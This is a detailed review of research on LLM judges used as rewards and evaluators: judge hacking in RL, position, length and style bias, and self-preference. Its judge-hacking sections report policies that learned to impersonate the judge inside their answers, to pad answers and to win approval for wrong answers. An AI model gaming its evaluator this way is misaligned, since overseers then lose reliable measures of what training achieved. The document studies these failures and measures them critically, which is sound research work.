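Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, though the Llama judge's rate rose only about a third as much as that of the policy's own judge. Requiring judges from all three families to agree did not solve the problem, and using that panel as the training reward made it worse. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

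Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown an answer scores how plausible it looks and doesn't work out whether it is right. The best evidence comes from testing the same judge with different procedures. When told to recompute the problem and reject if unsure, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, although it could still see the policy's answer. These figures come from 128 questions.

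The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. If it had solved each one without being influenced by the policy's answer, it would have accepted a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake, at most about 7% of the time. It accepted wrong answers 72% of the time, so the policy's answer was influencing its verdicts, even though the judge was able to catch most of these errors.

Using the judge's independent solution as the reward prevented the inflation, though it didn't raise accuracy. This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. On a programming benchmark, Zhou had judges pick from 16 programs and compared their verdicts with the results of hidden tests. Having the judge write its own solution first cut the gap between the two from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose solutions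 were mostly wrong.

### Stronger judges and a reward from the key

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested policies that write out their reasoning. Wang used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, and some were about 16 times as large.

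The judges accepted more answers to new problems in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded this, yet no pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Acceptance and accuracy diverged much less with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, where the larger policy's accuracy stayed at 61% while acceptance rose from 66% to 78%. This judge accepted one answer, to a problem about counting the pictures drawn by three children, in which every step was right except the last, where the sum of 5, 8 and 28 was given as 31 instead of 41.

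Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less later (a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings). Even so, the 7-billion-parameter judge eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers it graded.

Training the larger policy on the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward had limited its accuracy. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points from the key, and the true gain could have been zero, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

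The result also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Wang's main measure took the policy's most likely word at each step. When Wang instead sampled answers at random, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points in 50 training steps under a 3-billion-parameter judge, while accuracy on the main measure barely changed. The policy had come to give its favored answers more consistently, which helps anyone who receives a sampled answer, but those favored answers were hardly better than before. Marking against the key also introduced some errors. Of 300 answers that the judge accepted and the key marked wrong, 5.7% were right answers that the marking software had misread.

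### A larger policy and a debate

Google DeepMind's experiment is closer to how companies train their models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

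When the judge alone set the reward, accuracy on new problems climbed to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues described, measured here against known answers. Before accuracy fell, training on the judge's reward produced more than half of the gain from training on the answer key, which peaked at 77.3%. Later, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by the 60% mark. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

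Debate training adds a critic, played by the same model under a different prompt. The critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge casts eight votes. The solver's reward is the fraction r of those votes that favor the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The 2.1-point improvement recovers 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's reward and training on the answer key's.

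That improvement is less certain than the reported 99.9% probability. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the probability too high. It also pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and compares them with a single run on the key. The stability matters more, because researchers without a key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions. Slower training would also delay exploitation, so part of the stability may not come from the critic.

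The critic also did not reliably help the judge find the truth. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques full of capital letters and claims of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They accept false arguments from the critic as long as the solver's first answer becomes more accurate, because they keep only that answer after training.

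Kenton and colleagues also asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, expecting a correct solution to expose a wrong one. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited a judge that scored solutions one at a time. They attribute this to the judge's choices depending on things other than correctness, a problem that could also affect other experiments that train on pairwise verdicts.

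According to the paper, exploitation is worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. But Wang's policies exploited judges many times their size, so a stronger judge is not enough to prevent it.

### Errors that spread to new questions

Overall accuracy may not show what a policy has learned from its judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for an abstention.

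A judge's mistakes about single answers mostly affected only those questions. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. Mistakes about a kind of question spread much further. One judge, set to accept only answers it rated almost certainly correct, rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states in the training data. The Llama policy then refused to answer 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital 94% of the time.

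In another run, changing only the twelve verdicts by hand moved the refusal rate from 5% to 90%, so those verdicts were the cause. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the abstention rate, because the policy answered more questions of other kinds. A majority vote of five judges led to the same loss. An answer key will expose such a failure only if researchers break down the results by question type.

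Preferences about form also spread. A grader that rewarded long answers produced longer answers to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

### Judges on hard pairs

Other tests measure judges on fixed responses, with no policy being trained against the judge. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, so they look alike, but one is right and the other wrong. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. A judge that picked at random each time would therefore score about 25%, while one that picked at random once and chose the same response in both orders would score 50%.

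GPT-4o scored 56.6%. Reasoning models from early 2025 did much better, with 73.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 80.9% for o3-mini at its highest setting. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores up to 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached only 71.4%. The best recent judges can therefore avoid most of the mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024.

Judges may do worse on the mistakes of current models. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test with pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Each version uses questions that the model writing the answers sometimes gets wrong, so a model that judges its own answers, as in self-play, faces the cases it finds hardest.

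Judges make more mistakes on harder tests. On Hard2Verify, where judges must find flaws in reasoning, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports scores out of 100 of 83.9 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 reported a flaw, it was usually right, but it missed more than a third of the real ones. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which pairs valid formal proofs with faulty ones, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 46% and 72% and GPT-5.2 scored between 26% and 46%, depending on the type of fault. For proofs in ordinary language, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.715 between Claude Opus 4.7's scores and human grades.

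### From answer keys to open-ended requests

Most preference training uses requests that have no answer key. One view is that a judge that fails on questions with definite answers should not be trusted on these requests either. The tactics that worked on the Gemini judge support this view, since impersonating a judge and sounding authoritative don't depend on the question being mathematical. Liu and colleagues' policies also earned high scores for useless answers to ordinary requests. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering answers to be harder to tell from good ones when there is no objective truth to check against.

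But mathematics may be a harsh test, because a judge often has to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the final answer alone, so finding a flaw in the reasoning didn't show whether the answer was wrong. A judge can assess tone and clarity just by reading the text. Zhou's explanation of the failures, that judges score plausibility, fits this objection well. A judge that scores plausibility can accept a wrong sum because it looks right, but it does much less harm when assessing qualities like tone, because a letter that reads as polite to a careful reader is polite.

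JudgeBench only partly supports the objection. Overall, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems, which suggests that judging depends on solving. But judging was easiest relative to solving in mathematics, where GPT-4o judged 75% of the pairs correctly and solved 59% of the problems. In programming, it judged 60% of the pairs correctly and solved 74% of the problems.

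Judges can also weigh a quality differently from people even when they can detect it. *DevBench* (2026) examined 50 cases in which a model judge and human annotators disagreed about code. Most commonly, in 19 cases, the judge overlooked a subtle logical error. In another 19, it scored the work too low, either because its standard for documentation was stricter than the annotators' or because it rated correct but unusual code as less readable. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the judge was wrong.

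A judge's slight bias toward length or a confident tone may be more dangerous in training than a missed arithmetic error. Missing the error rewards one wrong answer, while the bias affects rewards on every prompt, and Yue and Vance found that policies carry preferences about form to new questions. Few open-ended requests are about tone alone. Advice about a medicine can be clear and kind but wrong about the dose, and the judge then has to detect a hidden error, as it does in mathematics.

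*JudgeProfile* gives a rough idea of how different the two kinds of task are. Judges that score around 90% on JudgeBench score between 59% and 66% on Arena-Expert, where the reference is people's votes on responses to expert-level prompts. People disagree with one another about these responses, so an unknown part of the gap isn't the judges' error.

For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and keeping a more powerful judge out of training to stand in for the truth. This would be the gold-judge design again, with the same risk that the policy fools the stronger judge too. Human labels on a sample of the trained policy's own responses would be a more independent check. The sample would have to come from late in training, when Kenton and colleagues' judge was least reliable.

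## Position, length and style biases in model judges

A judge's preferences about form are easier to detect than a hidden factual error, because a researcher can vary the order, length or tone of two answers, keep their content the same, and see whether the verdict changes.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran several of these tests in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions on subjects from mathematics to role play. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time.

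GPT-4's 85% agreement with people excludes ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie whenever GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. The figure therefore covers only 64% of the votes and leaves out the cases in which position decided the outcome. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The lower end of that range is more relevant to preference training, because two versions of a policy from the same training run are usually closely matched.

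Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the comparison with 21 judges, and the best still agreed with people only 85% of the time when ties were excluded. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at most 0.51, and they take the gap as a sign that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. Ties probably explain much of the gap, because 85% agreement on a two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70, while 66% agreement on a three-way choice gives 0.49. MT-Bench also separates judges poorly. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 scored within two points of each other there, but 29 points apart on JudgeBench, where one answer is known to be right.

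### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed the two answers to model judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs. It chose whichever answer came first on 30% and whichever came second on 5%. Random guessing on close pairs would have split the inconsistent verdicts evenly, so most of GPT-4's inconsistency was a preference for the first position. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75% of the pairs.

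The test is deliberately hard because it compares two answers from the same model, which are often about equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 98.8% of the time. Consistency also varied by subject and was 86% in mathematics and coding but 42% in writing.

A verdict can also change because the judge is inconsistent. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measure this by sending each original prompt twice. If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts on a plain repeat and 20% when the answers swap places, the excess is 12 points. They call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points. They found that current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly change their verdicts after a swap. Their pairs came from public preference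 datasets in which one answer was already marked as better, so closer pairs might still reveal a bias.

Other recent results are more mixed. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.5 points) gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun, so repeating a test in the same order would have made them look reliable.

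A judge's bias on one task may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4 was among the more biased judges on MT-Bench, but in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, it was the only one of eight judges with no clear order effect in either condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 cases in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order, and Haiku favored the second summary in 794 of them. A judge can also lean in opposite directions on different questions and have an overall lean near zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports position effects on 24 of 29 questions for GPT-4.1-mini, but the model's overall preference for the first answer (17 questions to 12) could have been chance.

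Researchers can easily neutralize position bias by counting a win only if the judge prefers the answer in both orders, or by randomizing the order, as AlpacaEval does. Randomizing turns the bias into noise, which makes a real difference between models look smaller but can't create one. Suppose a model deserves to win 70% of comparisons, but on one prompt in five the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The model wins half of those, so its measured win rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%.

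### Padding an answer

Length bias is harder to deal with. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Newer judges differ in the direction of their length bias as well as its size. *Judging the Judges* (2026) scored judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, where a positive score means the judge preferred the longer one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). When the shorter answer had been cut and was incomplete, all five judges tested chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet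 4 could tell filler from content.

A judge biased against padding will pass a test that pads only the worse answer, because the bias favors the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer in a separate test.

Studies of unaltered answers find much smaller effects. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that the longer response won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges, and concluded that length bias is now small. The correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.0025, yet the same model strongly favored the expanded answers in *Judging the Judges*. Ordinary answers differ in many ways besides length, so a judge can reward padding and still show almost no correlation. The padding test is more relevant to preference training,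 because a policy can learn to pad its answers.

### Changing style while keeping the facts

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked which qualities decide a judge's verdict. Using an earlier version of Arena-Hard, they told the judge to rate five criteria and give an overall preference. They then correlated each criterion's score with the overall score across the models they tested, averaging over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

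| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't show that style drove the verdicts. The same judge produced both ratings in the same reply, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating, as happened with the classmates' ratings that Campbell and Fiske examined.

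The second experiment by Feuer and colleagues is better evidence, because they rewrote their top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, making the answers concise lowered it by 63%, and giving them an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Most users would also dislike sarcasm, so some penalty is reasonable, but one seven times as large as the penalty for a factual error is hard to defend. The comparison is uneven, though, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one fact, which GPT-4o-mini may not have recognized as wrong. Some of the penalty for conciseness may also reflect lost content, although the rewriting instructions said to keep every factual claim.

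Feuer and colleagues also combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into one measure of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared three fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models before and after DPO training. The table shows the change in points, with each model named after its fine-tuning data.

| Model | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
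|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

All three models improved according to the judge, but their world knowledge fell by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction following were all within their margins of error. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences don't correlate with measures of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. That is a little too strong, since the model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also became clearly safer. All three models used the same preference data and base model, so other training recipes could give different results.

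Sensitivity to tone may return with cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which cost about a thirty-seventh as much as current language-model judges. Most are language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

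### Rewording the judge's prompt

Changing a judge's prompt can change its verdicts on the same answers. Zheng and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order and length of the answers. Dropping those instructions, along with the request for an explanation, lowered GPT-4's consistency only from 65% to 62.5%, so the warnings can't have helped much. Asking the judges to score each answer instead of choosing between them raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 46% to 55% but lowered GPT-4's to 51%. Renaming the two assistants cut the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favored the first answer from 75% to 11%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

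Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but left its agreement with people about the same, so a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

Prompt details also affect rankings. Feuer and colleagues varied the components of Arena-Hard and found that the judge's instructions and the choice of baseline mattered most. For judges that score answers against a written rubric, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order within the rubric with a balanced mix of orders. Switching between the two changed the top-ranked response on 21% to 38% of prompts, even for the least biased judge. Such a change directly alters the output of best-of-n.

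### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how strongly AlpacaEval rewarded length. When they told the benchmark's baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

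Their correction estimates the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For each instruction, they model the judge's preference as:

P(model preferred to baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction term)

Here θ is the model's general advantage, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so that extra length matters less and less, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. The procedure has three steps:

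1. Fit all the models on the leaderboard together to estimate how difficult each of the 805 instructions is.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the results.

Suppose a model has θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8, and the instruction term is zero. When its answer is the same length as the baseline's, its predicted win rate is 45%. When its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the predicted win rate rises to 60%.

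After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the prompts for brevity and detail. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places in the ranking. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Answers with almost no content have also scored highly on automatic benchmarks, which is partly why Dubois and colleagues limit the size of φ.

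Critics can object that length is often part of quality. The regression estimates φ by checking whether a model wins more often on the instructions where its answers are relatively long. But a model's answers may be longer where they contain more information, and the correction would then remove a true gain. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) supports part of this objection. It separates an answer's trustworthiness from the amount of information it contains, and finds that length affects win rates mainly through the amount of information. It also finds that DPO produces answers that people prefer, but that the length of those answers exaggerates the gain on AlpacaEval.

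Across 38 models, correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is the best evidence that the correction doesn't mostly remove true gains. The correlation should have fallen if it did, or if voters favored length as much as the judge, so the judge probably favored length more than the voters did. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the p-value for the increase was 0.07, and a better ranking overall doesn't show that the correction is right for any particular model. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want to compare models at equal length.

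Another option is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) kept pairs that differed by at most three tokens, and its new reward model still won 52% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the setting. This avoids the regression's assumptions, but it left only 100 to 250 pairs per setting, too few to distinguish 52% from an even split. It also drops every prompt on which the better answer needed to be longer. If the raw and corrected win rates favor the same model, the conclusion doesn't depend on the length correction. If they disagree, someone has to read the longer answers and decide whether the extra text is useful.

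### Which biases cancel

A claim that training improved a model rests on the difference between two scores. A bias that affects both scores equally cancels out of the difference, but a bias toward something that training increases looks like improvement.

Suppose that before training, a policy's answers are as long as a fixed baseline's, but its true reward is 0.2 lower, so it should win 45% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Method A raises the policy's true reward by 0.4 without changing the form of its answers. Method B makes the answers 150 words longer without changing the true reward. One judge is biased toward headings, which the policy always uses and the baseline never does, and adds 0.5 to the score of every answer from the policy. The other judge adds 0.4 for every 100 words by which an answer is longer than the baseline's.

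| | Before training | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Judge that likes headings | 57% | 67% | 57% |
| Judge that likes length | 45% | 55% | 60% |

The judge biased toward headings overrates the policy by about 12 points throughout, but it measures the gain from each method almost correctly because the error cancels when scores are subtracted. The cancellation is exact for rewards and approximate for win rates. The judge biased toward length scores the untrained policy without error, so a validation study on that policy's answers would not detect the bias. After training, however, this judge measures a gain of 15 points for method B and ranks it above the method that worked.

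The size of this bias is realistic. The extra length in the example adds 0.6 to the reward, and prompting GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its AlpacaEval win rate by the equivalent of 0.59 in reward, though some of the added detail may have been useful.

Randomizing the order cancels position bias, apart from the shrinkage described above. Length bias often doesn't cancel, because preference training tends to lengthen answers. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human labels, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) found that reinforcement learning without length control produced substantially longer responses than training with it. A judge can also favor its own outputs, though *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this bias largely disappeared under controls. It would cancel only if training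 didn't make the policy more like the judge.

Researchers can check whether a judge's bias explains a higher win rate by measuring the suspect feature before and after training. If the answers haven't become longer, a preference for length can't explain the increase. If they have, a regression can remove the estimated effect of length. The same method works for other features that software can count, such as lists, and some public leaderboards use it to adjust for style. A confident tone is much harder to count, even though a policy can learn it just as easily.

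## Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a judge that picks its own answer may be picking the better one. A judge may also favor answers written in its own style, which combines many features that software can't easily count.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, and Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above 18.8%. These win rates mostly reflect the quality of the answers rather than how much each model favors its own, since the other judges also ranked Opus's answers first overall and Qwen's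 last.

Human labels are the obvious control, but they are expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated that having people score 2,000 responses would cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $78 for two model judges. Most recent studies therefore look for a control that needs few or no human labels.

### The same answer, different judges

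Ansari and colleagues had eight models rank the same answers, including their own. Their main measure is the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. All eight favored themselves, by between 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7.

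The published figures imply that the other judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias could not have exceeded about 1.0 positions. Its seemingly moderate bias of 0.97 was close to that maximum. The measure can therefore detect little self-preference in the strongest model.

A similar check works for two models judging each other. If both apply the same standard, and model A prefers its own text to B's 60% of the time, then B should prefer its own 40% of the time. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran this check on news summaries by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. For every pair of models, the two rates added up to more than 100%.

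Neither design shows which judge is right. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of its own answers could in principle reflect merits that the other judges' ratings did not. A judge may also favor a general quality, such as caution, that its own answers happen to have. It would then rate cautious answers by other models just as highly.

### Answer keys

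With an answer key, researchers can look only at outputs that are wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used two benchmarks that software can mark: IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which runs programs against hidden tests. They turned each instruction or test into a yes-or-no criterion, asked 12 judges whether each output met it, and calculated:

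self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that is equally lenient to all models gets a ratio of 1. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. All but one of the ratios there were above 1, but only two were clearly above it, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 had an interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

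A strong model fails mainly on hard problems, where any judge would struggle to spot the error. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often all 12 judges marked them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much of its apparent bias.

Even a ratio of 20 doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 favors programs because it wrote them. A model that misinterprets a problem when writing a program may misinterpret it in the same way when checking the program. The policy and the judge then share an error that inflates the score as much as favoritism would, and hiding the author's name from the judge can't correct it.

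Marking one criterion at a time produced less self-preference than choosing between two responses, though not clearly less than giving a single overall score. The bias also appeared on HealthBench, where the criteria for medical advice are more subjective and the reference was a majority vote of five judges. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100. Two Llama 4 judges showed the opposite bias, passing their own failures less often than other models'. In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, the rubric barely reduced the average bias, which was 1.22 positions with it and 1.26 without it.

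### Pairs matched for quality

To compare answers of roughly equal quality, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer in matched pairs written by other models.

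Yang and colleagues tested models on ordinary requests and found that eight favored themselves, nine favored others, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. The Claude result seems to conflict with the ratio of 1.8 that Pombal and colleagues found for the same model, but they measured self-preference on errors in code.

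The matching is imperfect because scores contain noise. Suppose one model's answers have an average true quality of 8 and another's 7, and half the variance in each model's scores is noise. If both score 7.5 on some prompt, the best estimates of their true quality are 7.75 and 7.25. The stronger model would then have good reason to prefer its own answer. This could produce some of the positive results for strong models and negative results for weak models, though not Claude's.

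Yang and colleagues also overstate what the baseline does when they say that subtracting it removes general preferences for a style. The target in each baseline pair is arbitrary, so the baseline is about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it therefore corrects for inconsistent judges, but not for a judge whose own answers are in the style it prefers.

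Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference using choices instead of written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten then scored the choices on a seven-point scale. Even without text, a simple classifier identified which model had made the choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than the others', and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, but most other judges also rated Kimi's choices highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the choices and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

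According to Chae and colleagues, other work also suggests that much of the apparent bias is justified or accidental. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, largely because those answers are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty. If researchers look only at cases where a judge's own answer is worse, a judge that guesses will still choose its own answer half the time, and a careless measure will count each of those choices as bias. Pombal and colleagues' ratio avoids this problem by comparing a judge's mistakes about its own answers with its mistakes about others' answers.

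These results contradict the medical study less than they seem to, because Chae and colleagues' task removed wording and format, the features most likely to produce the bias in ordinary answers. The remaining disagreement is about how large the bias is in text, and estimates vary so much between models and tasks that a single correction factor would be useless.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of recognizing their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

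They acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove cause. The questions "which did you write?" and "which is better?" also present the same two summaries in the same format, so a model heavily trained to pick its own summary for the first question might, as a side effect, pick it for the second.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest instead that judges prefer their own output because it is familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own output is usually predictable to it, so a judge would favor its own output even without recognizing it.

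The later evidence is divided. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference tracked self-recognition and output length more closely than perplexity. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges showed most of their bias even when the authors were hidden, and revealing the names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. This suggests that the bias comes from features of the text, but doesn't show that perplexity is the one responsible.

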